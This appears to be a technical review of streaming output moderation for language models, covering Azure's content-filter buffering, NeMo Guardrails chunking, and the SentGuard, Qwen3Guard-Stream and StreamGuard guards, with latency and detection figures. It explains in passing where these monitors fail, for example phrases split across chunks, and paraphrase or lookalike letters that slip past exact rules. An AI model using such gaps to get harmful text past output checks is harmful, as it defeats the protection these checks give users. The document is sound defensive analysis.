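Users have complained about Azure's buffered streams since at least May 2023. In *problem with streaming chat api*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, 陆 (2023) wrote that text from GPT-3.5 arrived a line at a time through Azure but streamed normally directly from OpenAI. Another user suspected the content filter and suggested applying to have it disabled.

The most detailed report is a log from October 2023, *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work*, in which Gavro (2023) counted the lines that arrived from Azure each second. In one test with GPT-3.5, two lines arrived at once, nothing came for four seconds, and then 262 lines arrived within one second. The request capped the answer at 128 tokens, and each message in such a stream takes two lines, so the burst was essentially the whole answer. The same happened with GPT-4 after a nine-second pause.

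This happened only when Gavro forced the model to make a function call, which means returning structured data for a program to use. When the same models wrote ordinary text, the lines were spread over several seconds. The GPT-4 run never had more than 56 lines in one second, or about 28 tokens, so any chunks in that run must have been fairly small. The log shows that Azure sometimes held an entire answer, but it doesn't show that ordinary chat on Azure was this slow, or what caused the delay. A Microsoft employee replied that content filtering can affect streaming, "especially for Asian languages", and that the company was working on improvements.

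In June 2024 a developer on OpenAI's forum reported a longer wait with GPT-4o on Azure. The log in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* shows a gap of about 18 seconds between the first message and the second, and two milliseconds between the second and the third. The first message probably contained no part of the answer, because its creation time is zero, as it is in Microsoft's sample streams for the message that reports the check on the user's prompt. If so, the user would have seen an empty screen for those 18 seconds. After switching to the asynchronous filter, the developer reported that the model responded at "lightning speed", but posted no second log.

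The switch has since become standard advice. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI programming kit made by the web tools company Vercel, describes Azure's streams as slow and arriving "in big chunks". It passes on users' suggestion to change the streaming mode from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter", but doesn't mention that the app's users may then see harmful text, or that the developer should build a way to remove it. The page also offers a function that displays the chunks one word at a time, which leaves the check in place but doesn't make the first words arrive sooner.

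These reports are anecdotes from support forums, where developers who were happy with the default had no reason to post. They don't show how common long pauses were, whether Azure still produces them, or how many customers have switched.

Vendors have published little about how much delay these modes add. When Microsoft announced the asynchronous filter, it promised "significant latency improvements" for streaming, but its documentation for the two modes gives neither the size of the default buffer nor a typical delay. AWS states only that its synchronous mode introduces "some latency". The closest vendor measurement is from NVIDIA, whose own checking software took a mean of 0.55 seconds to show the first token with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off. That test compared unbuffered streaming with waiting for the whole answer, so it doesn't show how much delay releasing text in chunks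 adds. We also lack figures for how many Azure or Bedrock customers use each mode.

### Who carries the risk after the switch

A safe default that developers can turn off is a reasonable choice. It protects users when the developer never looked at the setting, and it lets developers who know their product make an exception. A tool that twelve programmers use inside a company doesn't need the same protection as a public chatbot with teenage users, and Microsoft can't tell from a stream of tokens which one it is serving. With the buffer off, Azure still checks the user's prompt and stops the answer after a flag.

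The objection is that a developer can change the mode with one setting, but must write and test new code for the removal step it requires. Developers also have an incentive to stop after changing the setting, because they notice the delay in every test but may never see a flagged answer before launch. Users who eventually see one had no say in the setting and probably don't know it exists.

The public advice somewhat supports this worry. Vercel's page explains how to turn off the buffer but doesn't mention the removal step. In the June 2024 thread, a reply quotes Microsoft's promise of "zero latency" but omits the warning that harmful content could reach the user. Neither source shows what developers did afterwards, and some may have built the removal step without mentioning it. Microsoft recommends the step but doesn't describe any test that a customer must pass before turning off the buffer.

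Holding text by default seems right, since developers who haven't considered the matter shouldn't expose users to unchecked text by accident. The opt-out is harder to defend in its present form. Microsoft could supply ready-made removal code with the asynchronous mode. It could also let customers choose a smaller buffer, as AWS does for agents. Developers who object only to jerky text can already smooth it on the page and keep the check. Smoothing doesn't help when users wait 18 seconds for the first word, but a smaller buffer might shorten that wait without releasing unchecked text.

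## How NeMo Guardrails and similar tools choose how much to hold

Unlike Azure, NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source checking software, lets developers choose how much text to collect for each check. They also choose how much earlier text each check includes, and whether users get the text before or after the check. Some other tools hold only the opening of an answer and stream the rest. With any chunk size, a forbidden phrase can begin in one chunk and end in the next, after the user has received the beginning.

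### NVIDIA's three settings

According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, when developers attach checks to the output, NeMo Guardrails holds the whole answer unless they turn streaming on. With streaming on, the software gathers new tokens until it has a full chunk, 200 tokens by default, and then checks it. It includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in the check for context, but doesn't send them to the user again. By default, users receive each chunk before it is checked, but developers can change the stream_first setting so that users receive only chunks that have passed. Azure and Bedrock check text before sending it by default.

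In the earlier example of a 400-token answer, the model writes 80 tokens a second, each check takes 0.1 seconds, and a harmful instruction runs from token 190 to token 240. If the developer has chosen to check before release, the tool checks the first chunk when it fills at 2.5 seconds. This check covers tokens 1 to 200, which include only the first 11 tokens of the instruction. If those aren't enough to trigger a flag, the user receives all 200 tokens at 2.6 seconds. The second chunk is full at 5 seconds, and its check covers tokens 151 to 400, including the whole instruction. The check flags the text at 5.1 seconds, so the user never receives the second chunk, but the 11 tokens at the end of the first chunk stay on the screen.

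With the default setting, the checks run at the same times and give the same results, but the model has finished by 5 seconds, so the user has the whole answer before the flag arrives. In an answer of this length, the default can't stop any harmful text that starts in the second half. If the harmful text starts at the first token and the first check catches it, the user still receives about 208 tokens, compared with 48 in the earlier example with 40-token chunks.

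NVIDIA gives conflicting accounts of when the software sends text to the user by default. According to the documentation, the software collects 200 tokens, sends them to the user and then runs the check. In that case, the user in the example would see nothing for 2.5 seconds, and sending the text before the check would save only the 0.1 seconds the check takes. According to NVIDIA's streaming guide, the software sends tokens as the model writes them, while also collecting them for the check.

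NVIDIA's timing test fits the guide better. With GPT-4o and the default settings, the first token took 0.55 seconds on average and never more than 0.93 seconds. GPT-4o would have had to write over 350 tokens a second to fill a 200-token buffer in 0.55 seconds, far above its usual speed. Short answers don't explain the result, because complete answers took several seconds on average. Developers who rely on either description should time their installed version.

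### What the chunk size changes

NVIDIA says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give checks better context for tasks such as detecting invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but checks may miss violations that span chunks. The company gives no error rates for these sizes. If the software checks each chunk before releasing it, the example user sees the first text after 1.7 seconds with 128-token chunks, 2.6 seconds with 200 and 3.3 seconds with 256.

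The documentation also includes two sample configurations. For low latency, NVIDIA suggests sending 50-token chunks before checking them, with 20 tokens of context. For maximum safety, it suggests sending 300-token chunks after checking them, with 75 tokens of context, which would delay the first text in the example to 3.85 seconds. Smaller chunks also require more checking. At 50 tokens, the software runs eight checks on the 400-token answer and reads 540 tokens in total, compared with two checks and 450 tokens at the default.

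If tokens go out as the model writes them, a smaller chunk reduces exposure, to about 58 tokens with 50-token chunks, but doesn't make the first words appear sooner. The developer then has to weigh the benefit of earlier flags against their lower accuracy.

NeMo Guardrails uses one chunk size for the whole answer, so a developer can't set a short first chunk and longer later ones. Only the last chunk can be shorter. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, the buffer passes on whatever text remains when the stream ends, so the check covers that text too.

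Each check also includes only 50 tokens of context from before its chunk, so in a longer answer, the check on the third chunk starts at token 351. If a list of instructions begins at token 100 and becomes recognisable as harmful only at token 450, no single check covers both tokens.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe a change in how IORails, one of the two engines that can run the checks, handles a check that doesn't work. If a check on streamed output fails to run, the engine now blocks the text. It also reports an error when it can't read a safety model's verdict, which it previously counted as a pass. Azure sends text unfiltered when its filter is down. NVIDIA's choice is safer, but a broken check will now interrupt harmless answers too.

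### Tools that hold only the opening

DefenseClaw, from the network equipment company Cisco, is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between an application and the model's provider. In its blocking mode, it holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer (about 1,000 characters of English) and scans them before releasing anything. It then scans again each time the answer grows by at least 500 characters. Cisco describes no hold on this later text, so about 95 words can apparently reach the user between scans. If a scan finds a serious violation, the proxy sends a block message and ends the answer.

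The scans during the stream use only word rules, because Cisco considers a second language model too slow to judge each piece. The local check on the finished answer also uses only word rules by default, and Cisco's *Tuning* recommends keeping it that way when streaming delay matters. Cisco ships the proxy turned off, and when developers turn it on, it records violations but lets all the text through until they change its mode.

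DefenseClaw is stricter with tool calls, which are model outputs that trigger a program to do something, such as delete a file or send an email. It holds these until the stream has ended and they have passed inspection. This makes sense because a program may act on a tool call immediately, and a later warning can't undo the action.

Other systems hold much less. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a web translation system that holds only the first 64 characters, or about 12 words. (This is not the Yu who led the SentGuard project.) It guards against a different kind of failure, in which a model repeats its hidden instructions or the source text instead of translating. The system used to check for this after the stream had ended, and in one recorded case a model's instructions appeared on the screen before the check rejected them.

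The system now looks for known phrases from the instructions as the first characters arrive. Once it has 64 characters, it also checks whether they are mostly untranslated source text. If either check finds a problem, the system discards the attempt before the reader sees any of it and tries another model. In the recorded case, the hold delayed the first visible text by about 1.5 seconds. The example model would write 64 characters in 0.2 seconds, so even a small buffer can cause a noticeable wait when the model is slow.

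Yu also tested four bad openings on a published version of the code. The code held back all 235 characters, which would otherwise have appeared on the screen. But Yu wrote the openings for the test, and they averaged only 59 characters, so most of the failures had little chance to begin after the hold ended. The result confirms that the code works as designed, but not that holding back 64 characters is enough in practice.

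Holding the opening is a good way to catch mistakes that show at once, such as an answer in the wrong language, but it doesn't catch harm that comes later. This is a serious weakness in a safety check because harmful answers often begin with harmless words. Yu's system repeats its tests on the complete translation and replaces it if one fails, but the reader may already have read it. DefenseClaw's larger buffer holds the whole of an answer up to about 190 words long, but longer answers have the same weakness after the opening.

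If the check can process text as fast as the model generates it, someone reading from the top waits only for the first chunk, so a developer may as well hold every chunk until it has been checked.

Tools for finding personal data or applying company policies also differ in how much text they collect. OneTrust, whose software can classify and redact streamed text, lets developers choose how much to check at a time but recommends 50 to 100 characters for live chat and 500 to 1,000 for batch work. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* describes a gateway that collects as many tokens as the developer chooses, 50 in the example, and sends them to Amazon's guardrails.

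| Tool | Text collected before the first check | Time to write it at 80 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Yu's translation system | 64 characters | 0.2 s |
| OneTrust, default | 100 characters | 0.3 s |
| Kong, example | 50 tokens | 0.6 s |
| NVIDIA, default | 200 tokens | 2.5 s |
| Cisco, default | 1,024 bytes | 3.2 s |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because an email address fits in 50 characters, while a check for invented facts may need a paragraph. Yu and colleagues end each chunk at the end of a sentence instead of using a fixed size.

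### When a phrase straddles two chunks

Suppose a company adds a word rule that blocks the phrase "for internal use only", to stop its assistant from copying documents marked with it. The model writes the phrase, but one chunk ends after "for internal" and the next begins with "use only". If the software scans each chunk separately, it misses the phrase and the user sees all of it. If it scans the two chunks together, it finds the phrase and can withhold the rest, but "for internal" has already reached the user.

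For a phrase of known length, the software can find every match by carrying over a few characters from the previous chunk. "For internal use only" has 21 characters, so an overlap of 20 is enough, because a match that ends in the new chunk can start at most 20 characters before it.

Many rules match text of any length. For example, a developer might block any line that contains "admin" and later "password". Suppose the software carries 200 characters over from one chunk to the next, about as much as NeMo Guardrails does by default. If the model writes "admin", then a few hundred more characters, and then "password" in a later chunk, the scanned text may no longer include "admin". A longer overlap can fail in the same way, because the model can always put more text between the two words. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) uses this argument to show that no fixed overlap can enforce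 all rules of this kind.

Rescanning the whole answer after every chunk finds every match, but the total work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the software scans 256 times and reads 2.1 million characters in all.

### Remembering the match instead of the text

Frost's software makes the same decisions as a full rescan but processes each character only once. It runs in Bee, a product of the Singapore company HEOSSI, where Frost is founder and chief technology officer. Each rule has two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule once both have appeared, in either order. If a chunk breaks two rules, the software reports whichever comes first in the company's list.

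When a chunk arrives, the software updates its record of the patterns before sending anything. It releases the chunk if the answer still breaks no rule. Otherwise, it withholds the chunk and ends the stream. The block is permanent, whatever the model writes afterwards.

The record shows how far each possible match has progressed. With the pattern "cat" and the text "the ca", the software has matched two letters and needs a "t". For the rule about "admin" and "password", it only has to remember that "admin" has appeared on the current line, however far back. Computer scientists call this kind of matcher a finite automaton. The size of its record depends on the patterns rather than the length of the answer. The matching technique is old, and Frost claims novelty only for how the software combines it with release decisions.

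Patterns that match only whole words are harder, because the end of a chunk may not be the end of a word. Frost illustrates this with a rule that blocks any answer containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words:

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| "s " | "colors " | No match | No match | Release |
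| "color " | "colors color " | Confirmed match | No match | Release |
| "shape" | "colors color shape" | Confirmed match | Provisional match | Withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" looks like a complete word, but the next letter turns it into "colors". If the software permanently recorded a match after the first chunk, it would later block "colors shape", which doesn't contain the word "color". To avoid this, the software checks each chunk as if the text ended there, but uses a temporary copy of its record. It saves the match permanently once the next character shows that the word has ended.

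The last decision in the table can still be a false alarm, because the model might have been about to write "shapes", which doesn't match. If "shapes" had arrived in one chunk, the software would have released it. Frost acknowledges that the software blocks based on the text it has so far, but also writes that how a provider splits the text is "irrelevant" to the decision, which this example contradicts. A developer could avoid this kind of false alarm by holding an unfinished last word until the next character arrives, usually for a fraction of a second.

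### The theorem and the tests

By Frost's theorem, the matcher and a full rescan always withhold the same chunk. This holds for every rule in a restricted pattern language, every finite text and every way of cutting that text into chunks. The two methods agree at each step up to the first block.

The proof starts with single characters. A partial match that the next character can extend is either already in the record or begins at that character. The new character also shows whether the previous word has ended. So after every character, the record gives the same result as searching the whole text again. The proof then goes chunk by chunk. Both methods start with nothing blocked, and if they have agreed so far, they find the same patterns after the next chunk and make the same decision about it.

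A correct proof doesn't rule out programming errors, so Frost also tested the code. At every chunk boundary, the tests compared the Python and TypeScript versions of the matcher with a full rescan. They covered 101,653 cases with the company's private rules and 100,345 with a public set, and found no mismatches. Most cases were random splits of generated texts. Frost also took texts known to break a rule and split them at every possible character.

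On one computer, the matcher took a median of 30.2 milliseconds to process 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, compared with 96.6 milliseconds for rescanning with Python's built-in pattern search. With 8-character chunks, the matcher took 37.8 milliseconds and rescanning took 769.5. With 512-character chunks, Frost found that rescanning was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4 for the matcher. The built-in search is very fast, and at that chunk size it has to run only 32 times.

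Readers wouldn't notice these differences. The example model needs about 51 seconds to write 16,384 characters, and even the slowest result, 769.5 milliseconds in total, averages less than 0.4 milliseconds per chunk. A developer with modest traffic could rescan the whole answer each time and make the same release decisions with simpler code. The matcher is more useful on a busy server because, with 8-character chunks, rescanning would take about 1.5% of a processor core's time for each such answer in progress, while the matcher would take less than 0.1%.

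### What exact matching leaves exposed

The theorem proves that the software enforces its rules as written, but not that the rules catch harmful answers. Frost doesn't measure how much harmful text the rules miss or how many harmless answers they block. Bee has four such rules, which Frost describes as a small backstop. A model can get past them by paraphrasing or using a lookalike letter from another alphabet. Exact rules suit text with a fixed form, such as an internal document label, but recognising harmful advice takes a classifier or another language model. All of the matcher's results come from the company that uses it, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them.

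Even when a rule works, the software withholds only the chunk that completes the match. In the table above, the user already has "colors color " when the stream stops. That text is harmless, but another rule might block answers that contain both a card number and the word "Visa". If the number comes first, the user receives it before the software withholds "Visa". Such a rule is therefore safe only if neither part does damage alone.

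To keep a long match off the screen entirely, the software has to start holding text when the match begins. *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for the Drupal website software, does this for passages between two markers. It lets text through until it finds the start marker, then holds everything until it finds the stop marker and sends a replacement message instead. This method depends on a start marker, which harmful answers rarely contain. The stop marker may also never arrive, so the filter forces a check once it has held more than 8,192 bytes. With the example model, the user could wait about 26 seconds in the middle of an answer before that check.

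## How SentGuard holds one sentence while the next is written

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, cuts the text at punctuation, whereas a chunk of fixed size can end in the middle of a phrase. It shows each piece only after the piece passes a check. The model keeps writing during the check, so most of the checking doesn't delay the finished answer.

### From the buffer to the screen

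The main model's tokens collect in a buffer until they form a sentence. The software then sends the guard the user's question and the whole answer so far, including the new sentence. The guard is a language model with about 4 billion parameters, small by current standards. Its instructions are to judge only the answer and return "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". While the guard checks the sentence, the main model writes the next one. If the verdict is "safe", the software shows the sentence. If it is "unsafe", the software withholds the sentence and can stop the main model or replace the rest of the answer with a refusal.

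Yu and colleagues also cut at commas, so a "sentence" here may be only part of one. For example, "First, preheat the oven." makes two chunks. The chunks in their timing test averaged ten tokens, or seven to eight words. Their rules make no exception for abbreviations or decimals, so a chunk can end in the middle of "3.5", but the next check includes the complete number. Under these rules, a long bulleted list with no commas or full stops would be a single chunk, and the user would wait for all of it.

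With the running example's speed of 80 tokens a second and a check of 36 milliseconds, the first three chunks go through like this:

| Chunk | Model writes it | Guard checks it | User sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–125 ms | 125–161 ms | 161 ms |
| 2 | 125–250 ms | 250–286 ms | 286 ms |
| 3 | 250–375 ms | 375–411 ms | 411 ms |

The guard finishes each check long before the next chunk is ready, so it never falls behind.

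### What the overlap saves

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying test answers as if a model were writing them at a steady speed, rather than measuring it in a live product. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds on average. If the model pauses for every check, the answer finishes 576 milliseconds late (16 × 36). If the checks overlap with the writing, only the last one delays the answer, by 36 milliseconds.

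This works as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. With ten-token chunks, the guard can keep up with at most about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in 31.25 milliseconds, so the guard falls 4.75 milliseconds further behind with each chunk. Yu and colleagues report a total delay of 102.5 milliseconds at this speed.

A simple queue gives a slightly higher figure, though no user would notice the difference. The first chunk is ready after 31.25 milliseconds, and the guard then runs 16 checks without a break, which takes 576 milliseconds and ends at 607.25. The model finished writing at 500 milliseconds, so the delay is about 107 milliseconds. The paper's formula gives the same result (15 × 4.75 + 36), but the reported figure matches 14 waits instead of 15.

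A bigger limitation is that all these figures describe the end of the answer. A full hold also adds only 36 milliseconds by this measure, although it leaves the screen empty until the model has finished. The time to first visible text separates the designs much better:

| Writing speed | Unbuffered | SentGuard | Full hold, 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 50 ms | 536 ms | 8,036 ms |
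| 80 tokens/s | 13 ms | 161 ms | 2,036 ms |
| 160 tokens/s | 6 ms | 99 ms | 1,036 ms |
| 320 tokens/s | 3 ms | 67 ms | 536 ms |

With a slow model, SentGuard delays the first words by nearly half a second. Overlapping the checks with generation doesn't shorten that wait, and a version that paused for every check would show the first sentence at the same moment.

Readers also wouldn't notice the short pauses between later chunks, so the half second saved by checking one chunk while the next is written mainly helps software agents and people who want the end of the answer.

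### Can the guard keep up?

The simulation assumes that every check takes the average time and that a guard is always free. Both assumptions may be false on a busy service. At 80 tokens a second, each answer needs a check every 125 milliseconds, so a guard that handled one request at a time could keep up with only three answers at once.

Handling requests in batches should help a lot. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that checks every token, and its step took only 6.7% longer for 64 answers at once than for one. SentGuard may not scale as well, because each check involves reading a new sentence and writing a verdict. But it can use the time the model takes to write the next sentence, while a guard that checks every token has only until the next token. For a model writing 80 tokens a second, that is 12.5 milliseconds, and the HaloGuard step takes 23.7 milliseconds with 64 answers.

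The order in which the guard writes its output could matter more than the load. Yu and colleagues describe a format that puts the verdict before the supporting evidence, so the software can act before the guard has finished. But the released model writes the evidence first, according to its description on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models. In the example there, the guard writes roughly 40 tokens before the word "safe".

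Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, timed a model from the same family with twice as many parameters at about 19 milliseconds a token. If SentGuard needs half that, 40 tokens take nearly 0.4 seconds. A chunk would then take three times as long to check as to write, and a guard that checked every chunk in order would finish the 160-token answer about 4.5 seconds late. Since each check covers the whole answer so far, a developer could have the guard skip to the newest chunk whenever it falls behind, which would bring the final delay below a second. These estimates are rough, but they are a reason to time the released model before relying on the 36-millisecond figure.

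Guards that reason at length before giving a verdict are too slow for this design. Na (2026) measured about 10 seconds per verdict for one such guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, returns a score without generating any text. It takes 68 milliseconds, fast enough to rerun at the end of every sentence.

### Training on partial answers

Most safety data sets label whole answers. A guard trained only on complete answers has no training on unfinished ones. If a developer instead cuts up a harmful answer and labels every piece harmful, the guard learns to flag harmless openings.

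Yu and colleagues built a data set called StreamSafe to avoid both problems. It has about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some come from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety data set, and the researchers collected the rest by giving language models simulated harmful requests. In each harmful answer, an annotation marks the first sentence that gives clear evidence of harm.

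Suppose a harmful answer has 12 chunks and evidence of harm first appears in the fifth. The researchers make up to two safe examples from the text before it, one ending at chunk 4 and one ending at chunk 1, 2 or 3. They also make four unsafe examples, ending at chunks 5, 6, 7 and 12. The examples ending at chunks 4 and 5 have opposite labels but differ only by the harmful sentence. A harmless answer gives two safe examples, one from its first half and one with the full text.

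Yu and colleagues trained the guard first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones. They compared it with a version trained only on complete conversations. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each version had flagged by the end of the first, second and fourth sentence. WildGuardTest is a public test set, and StreamSafe here means the part of the data the researchers kept for testing.

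| Test set | Training | By sentence 1 | By sentence 2 | By sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Complete only | 53.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% |
| WildGuardTest | Complete and partial | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| StreamSafe | Complete only | 49.9% | 66.9% | 91.3% |
| StreamSafe | Complete and partial | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% |

The guard may just have become quicker to flag everything. Yu and colleagues argue that it hasn't, because the gains persist at later sentences, but a guard with a lower bar for flagging would also catch more harmful answers at every point. Ruling this out would require comparing the two versions' false alarms, and Yu and colleagues report only detection figures in their comparison.

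An experiment by Wei and colleagues with their own guard makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. When they labelled every token of a harmful answer as harmful, the guard wrongly flagged 137 of 467 harmless test answers and missed 10 harmful ones. With labels that rose as the harm emerged, it wrongly flagged only 38 harmless answers but missed 31 harmful ones.

The size of the guard made almost no difference, so a developer might as well use a small, fast one. Yu and colleagues trained versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and all of them flagged about 90% of harmful StreamSafe answers by the second sentence.

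### How early SentGuard detects harm

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 88.7%, compared with 71.5% for its strongest rival. A version trained only on complete answers did worse than that rival, so SentGuard's lead on this test set comes from the partial answers in its training data.

When the guard flags an answer at the second sentence, the user can already see the first. The StreamSafe percentages correspond to 282 of 517 harmful answers flagged at the first sentence and another 182 at the second. The guard flagged 34 more at the third or fourth, when the user could already see two or three sentences.

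Whether this is a problem depends on what the first sentence contained, because the count starts at the beginning of the answer rather than where the harm begins. If an answer opens with "That's an interesting question," and turns harmful in the next clause, a flag at the second chunk is on time. A flag at the first chunk can be a lucky guess from a harmless opening. The 83.5% on WildGuardTest may include some of these guesses, because the guard also reads the user's question and could treat an agreeable opening to a dangerous request as a bad sign. Counting from the first harmful sentence, which the StreamSafe annotations mark, would be more informative.

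Users seem to see little of a harmful answer before the guard stops it. Yu and colleagues report what fraction of each harmful answer the guard read before flagging it and how many tokens the early stop saved. These figures imply that the guard read roughly 16 to 23 tokens on average, depending on the test set. The software withholds the last chunk, so the user would typically see about 5 to 10 words. In the running example, unbuffered streaming with a check every 40 tokens exposed up to 36 words.

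The averages don't separate out the answers in which harm builds up slowly, and they exclude the ones that the guard never flags. Testing on StreamSafe also favors SentGuard, because it trained on other conversations from the same collection. When it judged complete answers, its F1 score was 98.7% on StreamSafe and 80.0% on WildGuardTest.

### The cost of stopping a harmless answer

On average across the five test sets, SentGuard flagged 7.41% of the harmless answers at some point. If errors were independent from one check to the next, an error rate of about 0.5% per check would produce this total for 16-chunk answers, and a harmless answer with 40 chunks would have a more than 17% chance of being flagged. But successive checks read mostly the same text, so the risk probably grows more slowly with length.

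For users, these interruptions could easily outweigh the delay. Over 1,000 harmless answers at the benchmark rate, the overlapped checks add 36 seconds of waiting in total, and pausing for every check would add just under 10 minutes. But 74 people lose their answer partway through. If each spends 30 seconds rephrasing the question, they lose 37 minutes in total, and some won't get an answer the second time either. A developer with spare computing power should therefore use it for a more accurate guard before a faster one.

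Other tests suggest that false alarms depend heavily on the guard and on where the text is cut. Na's ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose the threshold for early detection, and a stricter one would interrupt fewer harmless answers.

Wei and colleagues retested SentGuard after further training on each of their test sets. On three public sets, they ran it at the end of every sentence, and its F1 score was slightly higher than when it judged only the complete answer. On two others, they ran it every ten tokens, regardless of where sentences ended, and the score dropped from 92.5% to 82.9% on one and from 85.5% to 74.9% on the other.

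False alarms must account for that drop, because the repeated checks include one on the complete answer and so catch at least as many harmful answers as a single check at the end. For the first of the two sets, the scores imply that SentGuard flagged between 24% and 47% of the harmless answers at some point. Cutting in mid-sentence is a likely cause, but the data sets also differ in other ways, and the further training used only labels for whole answers, which may have undone some of what the guard had learned from partial ones. Wei and colleagues were also promoting a rival guard. Still, a developer who wants to use SentGuard should keep the cuts at punctuation.

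Developers can also choose how to treat text labeled "uncertain". In their streaming tests, Yu and colleagues mainly used a strict policy, which treats it as unsafe. A loose policy lets it through, which reduces false alarms but catches harm later. According to FriendliAI, even the loose policy can block a harmless answer that restates a dangerous request before declining it.

The buffer allows a third policy, which neither source tests. After an "uncertain" verdict, the software could keep holding the sentence until the guard has checked the next one. In the running example, this would delay the answer by about an eighth of a second, which is much better for the user than losing it. The next sentence would settle some uncertain verdicts. For the rest, the developer would eventually have to choose between blocking and release.

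These percentages don't show how often a real product would interrupt people, because the harmless answers in safety test sets tend to resemble harmful ones. XSTest, one of the five sets, consists partly of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Most people ask a chatbot for help with emails, code or recipes, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use is probably well below 7.41%, but nobody has published it for SentGuard. Na similarly warns that the ResponseGuard results are meant for comparing guards rather than for predicting how one will perform in use.

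The share of flags that are correct would also fall. In the StreamSafe test set, 43% of the answers are harmful or uncertain. Suppose a product has 100 harmful answers in every 100,000, and the guard catches 90 of them while flagging 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 500 harmless answers, more than five for every harmful one it caught.

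## How StreamGuard and internal probes check every token

SentGuard holds each sentence until it has passed a check. Other guards check every token, and some finish each check before the model can write the next token. Such a fast guard almost eliminates the delay between a verdict and the stop. However, it can detect harm only after the model has written part of the harmful passage, and without a buffer the user sees that part too.

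Some of these guards are separate models that read the answer's text. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the writing model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating each token.

### How a separate guard learns to judge single tokens

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token version of the Qwen3Guard safety models. It adds small classifiers to the last layer of Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One classifies the user's request, and another labels each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on everything up to that point. In strict mode, the guard treats controversial text as unsafe.

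To train such a guard, researchers need to know where in an answer the harm begins, and people rarely agree on the exact token. Zhao and colleagues therefore produced the labels automatically. They cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several language models continue each beginning. A beginning counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial and a large language model that saw only the beginning also judged it unsafe. The researchers labelled the last token of the first unsafe beginning, and every token after it, as harmful.

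The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Judgment to Interference*, uses simpler labels. A language model picked out the harmful sentences in each answer, and software then labelled their nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. The monitor is a separate model too, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also learned to judge whole answers, so that its verdict on each token would reflect how the answer was likely to continue.

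This training greatly reduced false alarms. Li and colleagues compared the largest monitor with a classifier of the same size trained only on whole answers. When both ran at every token, the classifier flagged about 37% of the harmless test answers and the monitor flagged 2.3%. The monitor caught slightly fewer of the harmful answers, 97.2% compared with the classifier's 98.4%.

### How StreamGuard forecasts harm

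StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built, predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, so a guard like Qwen3Guard-Stream may call them safe. StreamGuard should give them a high harm score, because most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

To train it, the researchers also cut answers off partway and had language models continue them, but they kept the average result instead of looking for a boundary. For each beginning, the target score is

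v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M) / M

M is the number of continuations, and h₁ to h_M are harm scores between 0 and 1, one for each completed answer. In the main experiments, four models wrote four continuations each, so M was 16. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard scored the completed answers. If 12 of them score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. For the finished answer, the target is its label in the data set, 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.

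In use, StreamGuard reads the request and the answer so far, estimates the score without generating any continuations, and treats anything above 0.5 as unsafe.

Writing the continuations for training takes a lot of computation. A 400-token answer would need 6,400 continuations if every token had a target. Kavumba and colleagues found that a version with targets at only the first token and then every eighth token performed about as well. That version would need about 800 continuations for the same answer.

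The targets also depend on which models write the continuations. A model that often refuses to continue makes a dangerous opening look safe, and one that readily writes harmful text can make an innocent opening look dangerous. When the researchers used only a small Qwen2.5 model to write them, StreamGuard stopped 85.9% of harmful answers on time, compared with 92.6% with the four-model mixture.

Even accurate forecasts can lead to harmless answers being stopped. Suppose an opening leads to a harmful answer six times out of ten. Its score is 0.6, so StreamGuard would flag it and also stop the four in ten answers that would have been harmless. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels treat the same opening as safe because 60% is below the 85% threshold.

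### Keeping up with the model

Whether a guard can keep up depends on the ratio of checking time to writing time,

ρ = r / g

where r is the average time for one check and g is the average time the model takes to write one token. If ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token is ready. Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions of StreamGuard against two Llama 3 models, which took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token. The last column gives the ratio for the running example, where the model writes a token every 12.5 milliseconds.

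| StreamGuard built on | Time per check | ρ, Llama 3 8B | ρ, Llama 3 70B | ρ, running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 | 0.26 |
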